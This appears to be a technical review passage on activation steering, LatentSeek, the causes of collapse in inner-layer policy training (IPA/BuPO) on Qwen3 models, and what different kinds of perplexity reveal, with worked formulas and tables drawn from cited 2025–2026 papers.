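*Pref-CTRL* (2026), a successor that trains the value function on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, consistently beat RE-Control. It still needs careful tuning of the step size and the number of steps, and the best settings may differ between domains.

### A policy gradient on a single answer

LatentSeek applies reinforcement learning to hidden states while the model is working on one problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, start from an ordinary worked answer and keep the last-layer hidden states for roughly its first fifth. The model then grades its own answer with a score $R$ between −1 and 0, and the program updates each state $z_t$ separately:

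$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta\,R\,\nabla_{z_t}\ln \pi(x_t \mid z_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the token that the state produced. The program turns the new states into tokens, lets the model write the rest of the answer and repeats until the score passes a threshold, typically for at most ten rounds.

Average accuracy over five models rose from 73.4% to 83.3% on GSM8K and from 60.8% to 64.6% on MATH-500. With a prompt that asked for a different answer format, the gains were 15.6 and 5.2 points. Some of this improvement probably came from better formatting, since the smallest model had scored 68% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 15% with the second. Replacing the gradient with random noise gave no gain on average.

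The text often became less fluent. In a problem about two trains, LatentSeek corrected the distance given in the original answer, but its reasoning included "BothThe the trains are same route west". Li and colleagues suggest that the best reasoning path for a language model need not look like human reasoning. A simpler explanation comes from the update rule. Because $R$ is never positive, each update pushes a state away from the token it has just produced and towards other likely candidates. This happens independently at every position, so neighbouring replacements may not fit together. The model then continues from a garbled opening, which may lead it to a different solution even if the garbling itself isn't useful.

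Li and colleagues do not give a fluency score, but they do compare answer lengths. In three of the four settings, the final answers averaged 96% to 98% of the original length. These averages are weak evidence about the edited answers, because many answers passed the threshold without any edits. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.05 updates per problem on GSM8K with the first prompt, so at least 95% of its answers there were unedited. In the fourth setting, Qwen2.5-1.5B with the second prompt needed 4.6 updates on average and wrote answers 3.8 times as long as the originals.

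### What a stronger push does to the next token

Activation steering is simpler, because it needs no gradient during generation. A developer runs the model on text that shows some concept and on text that doesn't, averages the hidden states for each set at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector $v$. During generation, the program adds it to the hidden state $h$ at that layer:

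$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out its effect in a simplified model, where the unembedding matrix reads the steered state directly. They assume that each context contains a single concept and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. Each unit of strength then adds a fixed amount $M_j$ to the score of token $j$ (apart from a constant that softmax ignores). $M_j$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. So

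$$P_j(\alpha) = \frac{P_j\,e^{\alpha M_j}}{\sum_k P_k\,e^{\alpha M_k}}, \qquad \frac{d\ln P_j(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = M_j - \bar M(\alpha)$$

where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ under the steered distribution. That average climbs as steering moves probability to tokens with a high $M$. A token's probability therefore rises while $M_j$ is above the average and falls once the average has overtaken it. Only the tokens with the very highest $M$ keep rising.

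Take the four words again and steer towards kitchens. Suppose that $M$ is 2 for *refrigerator*, 1 for *clear* and 0 for *blue* and *green*:

| Strength | *blue* | *clear* | *refrigerator* | Added cross-entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.44 |

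*Clear* peaks at a strength of about 0.9 and then fades. The last column is the increase in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of the steered model's perplexity on words drawn from the original distribution. Near zero, it follows

$$\Delta\text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(M)\,\alpha^2$$

with the variance taken under the unsteered distribution and averaged over contexts. The damage from a small push grows with the square of its strength, while the target's probability rises roughly in proportion. At a strength of 0.1, *refrigerator* gains about two percentage points and cross-entropy rises by only 0.0025 nats. This explains how a small push can look almost free when a larger one in the same direction is ruinous.

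The formula has no term proportional to $\alpha$ because the simplified model already fits its data perfectly, so a push can only make it worse. A real model might improve with a small push in a direction that happens to help. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the predicted U-shape around $\alpha = 0$ in all eleven language models they tested, using a million tokens of web text.

At high strengths, real models differ from the simplified one because they normalise the last hidden state. As the steering vector outweighs the rest of the sum, the scores approach those computed from the normalised vector alone. The next-token distribution no longer depends on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off at a high value. At a strength of 200, vectors for joy put words like *happiness*, *ecstatic* and *laughter* among the ten most likely next tokens. Sometimes punctuation dominated instead, and the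 concept appeared less often in the generated text than the theory predicts.

These cross-entropy figures measure how well a steered model predicts other people's writing. A model steered towards French would predict English web pages badly even if its French were perfect, so the curve doesn't directly limit how fluent the model's own writing can be.

### A small cost at one layer and a breakdown a few layers later

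Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measured text quality across layers and steering strengths. They gave the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to conceal its mistakes or to be dismissive of upset users, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, which here covers fluency, structure and grammar.

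Steering around layer 26 gave honesty scores of about 62 to 77, depending on the method, with coherence of 87 to 89. Around layer 29, compassion reached 71 to 78 with coherence of 87 to 95. The coherence loss was small partly because Herbster and colleagues looked for settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence the unsteered model had with a good prompt. Such settings exist, but they may be hard to find. When the same vector was added at every token, compassion peaked at layer 29, and at high strengths coherence fell severely beyond layer 30.

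Some of the damage also did not show up in coherence scores for single answers. The model did worse on three general benchmarks, including MMLU, at the settings chosen for this uniform steering. Its coherence declined over ten-turn conversations, and it reused more of its earlier sentences than it did with the other steering methods.

Fluency loss also depends on how many tokens are steered. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) held the steering strength constant and steered a random fraction of tokens to make text less toxic. On Gemma-2 2B, perplexity (measured with GPT-2) and the share of repeated three- and four-token sequences rose steadily with that fraction, and steering every token gave the worst or nearly the worst figures.

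### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The broadest comparison comes from Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They tested five ways to make a model write about a given concept or avoid toxic language:

- **Prompting** puts an instruction before the request, such as telling the model that it specialises in carrots.
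- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains small added matrices for 30 steps on example sentences.
- **ITI** finds a direction that separates the two kinds of text with a classifier, and adds it to the outputs of attention modules at the last token.
- **CAA** adds the average difference between pairs of examples to the same outputs for every new token.
- **Linear AcT** fits a linear map that moves the whole distribution of activations towards that of the target text.

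Macocco and colleagues tested Qwen3 at 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3-3B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. They used 60 concepts, from carrots to gymnastics, and generated 1,000 continuations for each combination of model, method and concept. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and began from general prompts like "Tell a story". A 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo2, scored each continuation 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: the concept, fluency and following the prompt.

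To check the judge, the researchers scored 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which method had produced them. Their fluency scores matched the judge's in about 85% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.78 for the presence of the concept but only 0.46 for following the prompt, partly because the judge gave full marks to text that merely elaborated on the instruction.

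On base models, steering worked only with a considerable loss of fluency. When it succeeded in adding a concept, the text often repeated it. Linear AcT, for example, made SmolLM3 write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced adding the concept with staying fluent, but prompting and fine-tuning did better on both. But all three steering methods beat prompting and fine-tuning at removing toxicity.

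On instruction-tuned models, steering barely added the concept. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2, but mostly because the text was almost the same as without steering. A high fluency score is therefore of little use without a measure of whether the steering worked. Steering was also less effective on larger models.

This seems to conflict with the results of Herbster and colleagues, who got a strong effect on an instruction-tuned model with 70 billion parameters. They credit better training examples and a careful choice of layer. Their goal may also have helped, since restoring behaviour the model shows under an ordinary prompt is probably easier than making it bring up carrots in an unrelated story. Macocco and colleagues seem to have compared only one setting per method, so their results don't show how much fluency a weaker push would have preserved.

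Macocco and colleagues then asked which easily computed statistics track the judge's fluency scores, using the averages for 48 combinations of model and method. Perplexity, measured by a separate 13-billion-parameter model, had a rank correlation of zero with fluency, partly because repetitive text is easy to predict. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81. A hundred words of the carrot sentence contain only six different words, a ratio of 0.06. The ratio worked well here because repetition was the main kind of damage, and they doubt that it would pick up subtler problems.

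### Do the fixes work, and what do they cost?

One common fix is to restore the hidden state's original length after the push:

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h+\alpha v}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}$$

Rescaling $h'$ to the original length of $h$ keeps later layers' contributions at their usual share of the running sum, but it shrinks the original content. If the push is at right angles to $h$, the original part shrinks to 71% of its former size when the push is as long as $h$, and to 32% when it is three times as long. Rescaling can't prevent the breakdown at very high strengths, because $h'$ then points along $v$ whatever the prompt was.

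Eshraghi and colleagues used this fix together with clamping, which keeps an activation at a set value or within a set range, and a penalty on repeated tokens. They applied all three to every steering method, so their comparison doesn't show how much each one helps or hurts. Steering also tends to make text repetitive, and the repetition penalty makes that problem look smaller.

Better evidence comes from Herbster and colleagues, who tested methods related to clamping. They measure how far each token's hidden state lies along the honesty direction and change it only if it falls below a threshold. One method moves the state to a fixed target value. Another reflects it across the threshold, so states just below the threshold hardly move. On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, the fixed target raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%. Reflection raised it only to 75.5% but preserved general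 ability best. The fixed target lowered Llama's benchmark scores when steering for honesty, because the hidden states for many neutral questions also lay near or below the threshold. Both methods caused less repetition in long conversations than uniform steering.

Steering fewer tokens is another option. In experiments by Eshraghi and colleagues, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Steering 70% of the tokens towards fear or sadness kept only a little over three quarters of the effect. But their main comparison holds the strength fixed, so it doesn't test the alternative of a weaker push at every token. If damage grows with the square of strength, halving the strength everywhere should cut the damage to a quarter, whereas steering half the tokens at full strength only halves it. A fair test of any of these fixes would adjust the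 strength until each method had the same effect on the target, and then have people rate the fluency.

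## Why does too much inner-layer training break the model?

Tan and colleagues blame a mismatch, because the full policy writes the answers while IPA optimises a different policy. The way the network works suggests four more possible causes:

- The upper layers receive inputs unlike those in their own training.
- The unembedding matrix changes to suit the inner layer, at the expense of the last one.
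- The inner layer loses information that later layers need.
- The inner layer's hidden state grows longer, which drowns out what later layers add.

These four are inferences. Nobody appears to have tested any of the five by changing one thing in a run that collapsed.

### The mismatch between the two policies

Tan and colleagues' best evidence for their explanation is that the KL divergence between layer 6's policy and the later layers' policies grew as training continued. They also call training an inner policy alone "fundamentally misaligned" with the full policy's objective.

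But the mismatch exists from the first step, including during the 30 steps that improve the model, so something else must make the full policy worse. The mismatch only explains why the objective doesn't correct the decline.

### Upper layers with unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the first one is right. Ignore normalisation, so that the full policy's scores are simply the inner layer's scores plus whatever the upper layers add. The table compares the starting point with two possible outcomes of the same inner-layer training:

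| | Before | After, same addition | After, changed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner layer's scores | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Upper layers' addition | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (−1, 3, 0) |
| Total | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |
| Inner policy's probability for the right word | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Full policy's probability for the right word | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

The middle column shows the result a developer would hope for. In the last column, the upper layers have the same weights as before, but their input has changed, so they now lower the right word's score and raise a wrong one's. The inner policy has improved as IPA is designed to improve it, but the full policy gives the right word a probability of 0.11.

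If the right word then appears in a correct answer, GRPO would raise its final score by 1 − 0.11 = 0.89 units, a strong correction. IPA instead raises the inner layer's score for that word by 0.21 units. That score was already high, and raising it further may strengthen the same reaction in the upper layers.

The numbers above are invented, but later layers do react to changes in earlier ones. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added. When they doubled one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the contribution, the next layer often put some of it back. The next layer reversed nearly all of the contribution along some directions but increased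 it by about half along others.

Such cancellation would protect the output at first. If the upper layers exactly cancelled IPA's change in the example, they would add (0, 0, 0), the total would stay at (2, 0, 0) and the full policy would still give the right word a probability of 0.79. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction began to weaken once a contribution exceeded twice its normal size. That could help explain why the model tolerates a short inner phase but not a long one, though they edited activations in a fixed model rather than training an inner layer on a reward.

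To get from 0.79 to 0.11, the upper layers must overcorrect or promote a wrong word. A known mechanism could cause the overcorrection. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers that lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. Worked maths solutions often repeat the same numbers and symbols. If Qwen3 has similar heads, they would lower the scores of those tokens when layer 6 started predicting them strongly. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that neurons which suppress tokens are densest in the final layers of every model it examined, so token suppression isn't limited to one head.

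Unfamiliar inputs only partly explain the results of the three single-layer runs. If they were the only cause, the layer 35 run should have been by far the safest, since it had only one untrained layer above its target, yet it produced severe repetition. Tan and colleagues suggest that the final decision is confined to the last layer, whose contribution they found to point in a sharply different direction from those of the earlier layers. Leaving just one layer untrained may therefore do a lot of damage if it is the last one.

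### Changes to the unembedding matrix

IPA trains the unembedding matrix whichever layer it targets, so this cause would explain why all three runs failed even though they had different numbers of untrained layers.

A rough calculation suggests that changes to the matrix could contribute to the collapse but are unlikely to cause it alone unless layer 6's hidden states are very similar to the final layer's. With a learning rate of one millionth, AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about one millionth per update, or 0.0008 over the 800 updates in 50 steps. Each row of Qwen3-4B's matrix has 2,560 weights. If every entry of the normalised final state has a size of about 1, and every weight in a word's row moves in the direction that raises the word's score, the score rises by about 2. IPA added the same amount to the inner layer's score in the example. This is close to a worst case,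 because layer 6's hidden states determine which way the weights move, and they would have to agree in sign with the final state at every entry.

Tied models have an extra problem because the same matrix also supplies the input vectors. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. In the tied version, gradients from the output side dominated the shared matrix early in initial training, and the matrix ended up much more like an untied model's unembedding than like its input embedding. This hurt the tied model's lowest layers. Even with a fitted decoder, predictions read from its input layer were about 9.2 bits of KL divergence from the final output, compared with 7.0 bits in the untied model. Scaling up the input-side gradients reduced the bias towards the output side,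 which is good evidence that the gradient imbalance caused it.

IPA changes the matrix far less than initial training does, so the size of this effect doesn't apply to IPA. The result still suggests comparing Qwen3-8B, which is untied, with Qwen3-4B. If damage to the shared matrix is the main cause of collapse, Qwen3-8B should tolerate a longer inner phase. The published 50- and 70-step runs used only Qwen3-4B, so they don't provide this comparison.

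### Loss of information that later layers need

Image classifiers with separately trained early modules lost information in this way, but they learned from scratch. Qwen3-4B already represents the information its later layers need when IPA begins, so IPA would have to remove that information to cause the same loss.

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (October 2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues studied what happens to information a model already has when a new reward ignores it. They trained small four-layer transformers to predict symbols from an artificial process with two hidden variables, then gave them a reward that depended on only one. The model could erase its knowledge of the other variable, reroute its decisions so that they no longer used that knowledge but still represent it, or rescale it so that it accounted for less of the variation in the activations but still influenced decisions.

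To tell these apart, Li and colleagues fitted a new linear probe (a simple decoder) after training and tested how well it could recover the unrewarded variable. They also swapped the part of the input that carried that variable and measured how much the model's decision changed. These are the results relative to the model before the reward, where 1 means no change:

| Training with the new objective | Decodability of information about the next symbol | Decodability of information about later symbols only | Effect on decisions |
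|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO and similar methods, with a KL penalty | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 |
| Policy-gradient methods without a penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, ten times as long, with heavy weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

In the study, training erased information only if neither the reward nor the next symbol depended on it, and only after 50,000 updates with strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. At the study's usual learning rate, held constant, that much decay would shrink an otherwise untouched weight to about 22% of its original size. Over IPA's 800 updates, with its much lower learning rate, the same decay setting would shrink it by less than 0.1%. Weight decay therefore can't have erased much by step 50.

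IPA could still overwrite information more actively. Li and colleagues rewarded the final output, whereas IPA rewards layer 6 for its own predictions and does not reward it for preserving the information that layers 7 to 36 use. Their small models also had far simpler tasks than competition mathematics, and a linear probe would miss information stored in a more complicated form. In released Qwen3-4B checkpoints from before and after post-training, they found that a probe could recover the hidden variables of an artificial sequence almost equally well, but that post-training also acted on the final output.

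Another of their results points to unfamiliar inputs as the cause. Even with a KL penalty, training rotated the directions that carried the unrewarded variable by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe fitted before training then failed, but a new probe still found the information. The untrained upper layers under IPA are much like the old probe, because they read layer 6's output with weights fitted to the original version. On current evidence, it seems more likely that the output still contains what they need in a form they can no longer use than that training erased it.

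It may also help explain why GRPO didn't repair the 50-step run. Li and colleagues froze their trained models and fitted a new linear output for a task that needed the unrewarded variable. This took 154 to 244 steps on the original model and more than 2,000 after supervised fine-tuning. The variable was still decodable after fine-tuning, but it accounted for so little of the variation in the activations that the new output was slow to learn it. The step counts don't transfer to a 4-billion-parameter model, but information can remain in a network and still be too hard to recover within a normal training run.

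### Growth in the hidden state's length

IPA can sharpen the unnormalised inner policy just by increasing the hidden state's norm. That effect would be consistent with the rising similarity and falling entropy in the layer 6 run.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a layer which normalises its input responds far more to the input's direction than to its length, so such growth would mainly shrink later layers' share of the sum. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1, their sum typically has length $\sqrt{L}$, and the next layer must add a vector of about that length to overwrite it. After 35 layers, that length is about 5.9.

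How much growth would do harm depends on the layer. Let $a$ be the length of the inner layer's state and $b$ the length of everything the later layers add, and suppose the two are at right angles. After the final normalisation, the later layers' part has a relative length of

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

For layer 6, we assume $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, which gives 0.97. Doubling $a$ lowers this only to 0.89, and the state would have to grow about sevenfold to lower it to 0.5. Only one layer remains after layer 35, so there we assume $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, which gives 0.45. Doubling $a$ lowers this to 0.24.

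So moderate growth would hardly matter at layer 6 but could seriously weaken the last layer's influence when layer 35 is the target. That might explain the repetition. If the last layer normally stops a phrase from recurring, and its contribution now counts for about half as much, the model could repeat the phrase because layer 35 favors it. The lengths used here are guesses, and measurements on Qwen3-4B would have to replace them. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half generally change the residual stream much less than earlier ones, except for the last few.

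Leaving out the normalisation also seems to help the model when the inner phase is short. Without it, BuPO averaged 58.51 on Qwen3-4B and 66.36 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 56.79 and 63.96 with it. If growth in length is a cause of collapse, omitting normalisation would help early and hurt later. Long runs with normalisation would test this.

### Why the damage persists once every answer fails

Once the full policy starts to fail, training gradually loses the means to repair it. If each answer to a problem has probability $p$ of being correct, all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$:

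| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

When all eight samples in a group fail, their advantages are zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update. Without a KL penalty or an entropy term, nothing else pulls the model back. This applies to both IPA and the GRPO phase that follows it.

A loop can then develop in which damage to the full policy leads to fewer correct answers, so fewer groups provide a training signal and the damage goes uncorrected. During IPA the problem starts before any group fails completely, because even a group with both right and wrong answers adjusts only the inner layer's probabilities. The correct answers also come from an increasingly damaged model, so layer 6 learns to predict worse text. The zero advantages in a failed group don't add to the damage, and if every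 group failed, the model would stop changing. Zero advantages explain why the model doesn't recover after something else has damaged it.

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) reports such a lock-in during ordinary GRPO. Dou trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions by reading documents, and scored any answer in the wrong format −2. The share of wrongly formatted answers rose from 21% at step 50 to 90.5% at step 100 and 100% by step 150. At step 200, the average score was −2, the advantage was zero in every group and the policy loss was exactly zero. A variant that also rewarded each reading step kept some variation in the scores and improved throughout the run.

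Dou's result comes from a single run with only two answers per group, and such small groups make a lock-in much more likely. At a 90.5% failure rate, both answers in a pair fail about 82% of the time, but all eight answers in a group of eight would fail only about 45% of the time. Still, groups with no correct answer are a practical problem on the kind of maths used for BuPO. *P^2O* (2026) set aside 1,980 hard problems during GRPO on a DeepMath subset, and some of them yielded no correct answer in six attempts. Adding an optimised template to the prompt restored some variation in the rewards. A developer might use the same method to restart a model that has locked in, as long as the model can still solve some problems with help.

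### Experiments that would separate the causes

Each suspected cause suggests a different change to a run that would otherwise collapse:

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between policies | Train layer 35 on answers sampled from layer 35 itself | The full policy lasts longer |
| Unfamiliar inputs | During IPA on layer 6, train layers 7 to 36 to keep the original model's output probabilities, and block that gradient below layer 7 | The full policy stays fluent |
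| Unembedding matrix | Freeze it, or give layer 6 its own copy | The full policy lasts longer |
| Lost information | After a collapse, freeze layers 1 to 6 and the input embedding, and retrain the rest on good solutions | Fluency does not return, and new probes find less information |
| Longer hidden state | Restore the normalisation and record the vectors' lengths | The vectors stop growing and the full policy lasts longer |
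| Zero-advantage loop | After 70 inner steps, add a saved correct answer to each failed group during GRPO | Accuracy recovers |

The first experiment works only if layer 35 can produce usable text, and it may not be able to. Tied models such as Qwen3-4B use one matrix for both the input embedding and the unembedding, so freezing the unembedding also freezes the input embedding. Giving layer 6 a separate copy of the unembedding matrix would be a cleaner test.

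In a published control, Tan and colleagues froze the layers up to the chosen one and trained those above it with GRPO. The model improved, which shows that the upper layers can learn from their original inputs. Because the frozen layers left those inputs unaltered, the control doesn't show how the upper layers perform on unfamiliar ones.

Adding a KL penalty on the last layer would be the most useful experiment for a developer, but it would be a poor way to identify the cause because it could limit the damage from several causes at once. In the small models that Li and colleagues studied, GRPO kept the original model's preferences among equally rewarded answers once the penalty's weight passed a threshold somewhere between 0.003 and 0.02. But Dou's run broke down with a weight of 0.10, so a penalty doesn't always prevent collapse. It would also hold back useful changes, so avoiding collapse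 wouldn't be much of a success if the model barely changed.

Most of these runs would need only small changes to the code that Tan and colleagues released, since one function computes the inner layer's ratio and handles its update. They also wouldn't need many repeats, because the difference between 30 and 70 inner steps on Qwen3-4B was almost 49 points, far more than the variation between seeds. When Tan and colleagues reran GRPO and BuPO with three random seeds on each of their four models, the standard deviation on every benchmark was less than two points.

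## What does perplexity reveal, and what does it miss?

Researchers use the word perplexity for at least three measurements, and in a single training run one of them can triple while the other two fall. All three apply the same formula, but to different probabilities or different text:

- Own-text perplexity uses the trained model's probabilities for text it has just written.
- Reference perplexity uses a second model's probabilities for that same text. The second model is often the version from before training.
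- Human-text perplexity uses the trained model's probabilities for a fixed set of passages that people wrote.

Tan and colleagues plot a perplexity that rises during the layer 6 run. What that rise means depends on which of these they plotted.

### One collapse, three readings

Write $\pi$ for the trained model's next-token distribution, $q$ for the reference model's and $p$ for the distribution of human writing. The logarithm of perplexity is an average negative log-probability. When the model scores its own text, each token $x$ turns up with probability $\pi(x)$, so the expected value is the entropy:

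$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[-\ln \pi(x)\right] = -\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\pi(x) = H(\pi)$$

When the reference model scores that text, adding and subtracting $\ln\pi(x)$ splits the result in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[-\ln q(x)\right] = -\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\pi(x) + \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)} = H(\pi) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The same step for human text gives $H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing exactly, but it doesn't change during a training run. Any change in human-text perplexity therefore comes from the KL term, as the model moves closer to the human distribution or further from it. These formulas describe one position in a text, and for a whole text each term becomes an average over positions.

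Take the four-word model again, which starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 and ends with 0.97 on *blue* and 0.01 on each of the others. Let the starting model serve as the reference, and suppose that people use the four words with the starting probabilities:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Own-text perplexity | 3.36 | 1.18 |
| Reference perplexity | 3.36 | 2.07 |
| Human-text perplexity | 3.36 | 10.15 |

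The trained model writes the reference model's most probable word nearly every time, so someone who saw only the reference perplexity might think the text had become more natural. Human-text perplexity rises, but the rise could reflect either damage or specialisation. If the task were a question to which the answer is "blue", the trained model would be the better one, and its human-text perplexity would still have tripled.

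A model's perplexity on its own text is linked to its entropy only if the program samples from the full distribution. If the program always took the most likely word, the starting model would write only *blue*, and its perplexity would be 2.0 instead of 3.36. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 during training, so the link should hold for their runs.

### A reading that stands still

Reference perplexity can also stay constant while a model changes a great deal. Suppose that at one point in a run the entropy is 1.0 nats and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.2, and that later the entropy is 0.2 and the divergence is 1.0. The model's text has become less varied and moved further from the reference, but the perplexity is $e^{1.2}$, or 3.32, both times because it depends only on the sum of the two quantities.

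This can happen with ordinary distributions. A model that had lost half its vocabulary, writing *green* three quarters of the time and *blue* the rest, would have a reference perplexity of 3.36, exactly the same as the starting model.

The remedy is to record the own-text perplexity as well and divide. Since the entropy appears in both, it cancels:

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{own text}}} = \frac{e^{H(\pi)+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)}}{e^{H(\pi)}} = e^{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)}$$

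In the example, the ratio goes from 1.22 to 2.72 while the reference perplexity doesn't move. The comparison requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. This holds when the reference is an earlier version of the same model, but not when it comes from another family. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* gives a correction for this. If model A's tokeniser splits a text into $n_A$ tokens and model B's splits it into $n_B$, then B's perplexity on A's scale is $\text{PPL}_B^{\,n_B/n_A}$. For example, if B has a perplexity of 10 over 1,200 tokens and A splits the same text into 1,000, B's perplexity on A's scale is 15.8.

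### What Tan and colleagues probably plotted

Tan and colleagues caption their curve as the perplexity of the full policy, which seems to exclude reference perplexity, where the probabilities would come from another model. They don't identify the text on which they measured perplexity in either version of the paper, and their code page describes a script for plotting entropy but none for perplexity. However, they trained their models with verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning. According to Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, verl's perplexity metrics score the answers that the model samples during training. Their tools therefore make own-text perplexity the most likely reading, though Tan and colleagues don't state it.

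If it is right, the perplexity curve is not independent of the entropy curve. In the first version of the paper, Tan and colleagues treat the full policy's higher entropy as useful exploration but its higher perplexity as a sign of too much inner training, even though these are the same change for a model's own text. A small rise may well help and a large one do harm, but neither curve shows where the boundary lies, so accuracy has to be used to judge whether a rise helped.

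Their explanation for the rise, the mismatch between the two policies, would also need an extra step. A policy's perplexity on its own text involves only that policy, so the formula has no KL term to capture a mismatch. The mismatch could raise this perplexity only indirectly, by making the full policy less certain of its next token. They could measure the mismatch itself by dividing layer 6's perplexity on the full policy's answers by the full policy's perplexity on those answers.

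Anyone with the numbers behind the two curves could determine whether the text was the model's own by comparing the logarithm of the perplexity with the entropy. If the curves coincide, it was. However, some programs compute a perplexity for each answer and then average them. For two equally long answers whose average negative log-probabilities are 0.2 and 3.0 nats, the perplexity of the combined text is $e^{1.6}$, or 4.95, but the average of the two perplexities is 10.7. A few garbled answers could therefore push an averaged curve well above the exponential of the entropy, even on the model's own text.

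Human-text perplexity, by contrast, can contradict the entropy curve, and it has a record of detecting severe damage.

### Edited models in 2024

Model editing changes a single fact in a language model by altering its weights without retraining it. ROME, one of the best-known methods, makes a small change to one weight matrix in an inner layer. As with IPA, the layers above keep their old weights but receive a new input. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed that one such edit can ruin a model. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produced meaningless text and did little better than guessing on three benchmarks after a ROME edit taught it that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

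Running benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so the researchers looked for a faster check. They collected 10,000 English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, and measured each edited model's perplexity on a sample of them. The correlation between perplexity and benchmark scores was nearly the same for all the sample sizes, the smallest of which was 50 sentences.

To test perplexity as a check for damage, Yang and colleagues edited three models (GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b) to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities from the unedited value up to about 50,000. A single ROME edit raised Llama2-7b's perplexity to 9,613, while 18 successive edits with a fine-tuning method raised it to only 97. Higher perplexity generally went with lower benchmark scores, and the rank correlation was statistically significant for every combination of model and benchmark. The correlation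 was weaker on two question-answering tests because scores there fell to the level of guessing early, while perplexity kept rising well after that.

Two edits to GPT-2-XL show what other measures could miss:

| False fact in the edit | Human-text perplexity | Accuracy on PIQA (%) | Locality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft makes the program Motion | 6,275 | 54.6 | 1 |
| Vanderbilt University has its headquarters in Toronto | 68 | 70.8 | 0 |

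PIQA is a common-sense test with two choices per question, so guessing scores about 50%. Locality, a standard measure in this field, checks whether an edit has left unrelated facts unchanged. The collapsed model received the maximum locality score, while the model that still worked received zero.

With ROME, some edits from CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, made all three models collapse. When Yang and colleagues applied the hardest of these one after another, almost every combination of model and editing method collapsed within a few dozen edits. But single edits to GPT-J from ZsRE, another standard set, did not cause collapse.

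This is good evidence that human-text perplexity detects severe damage. It is weaker evidence that perplexity detects the early stages, because the 23 versions varied so widely that even a coarse measure would have ranked many of them correctly. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity for noticing drastic changes in one model, not for fine comparisons between models. Nobody has reported whether perplexity on ordinary sentences changed noticeably in the BuPO run with 50 inner steps, which mostly damaged performance on hard problems.

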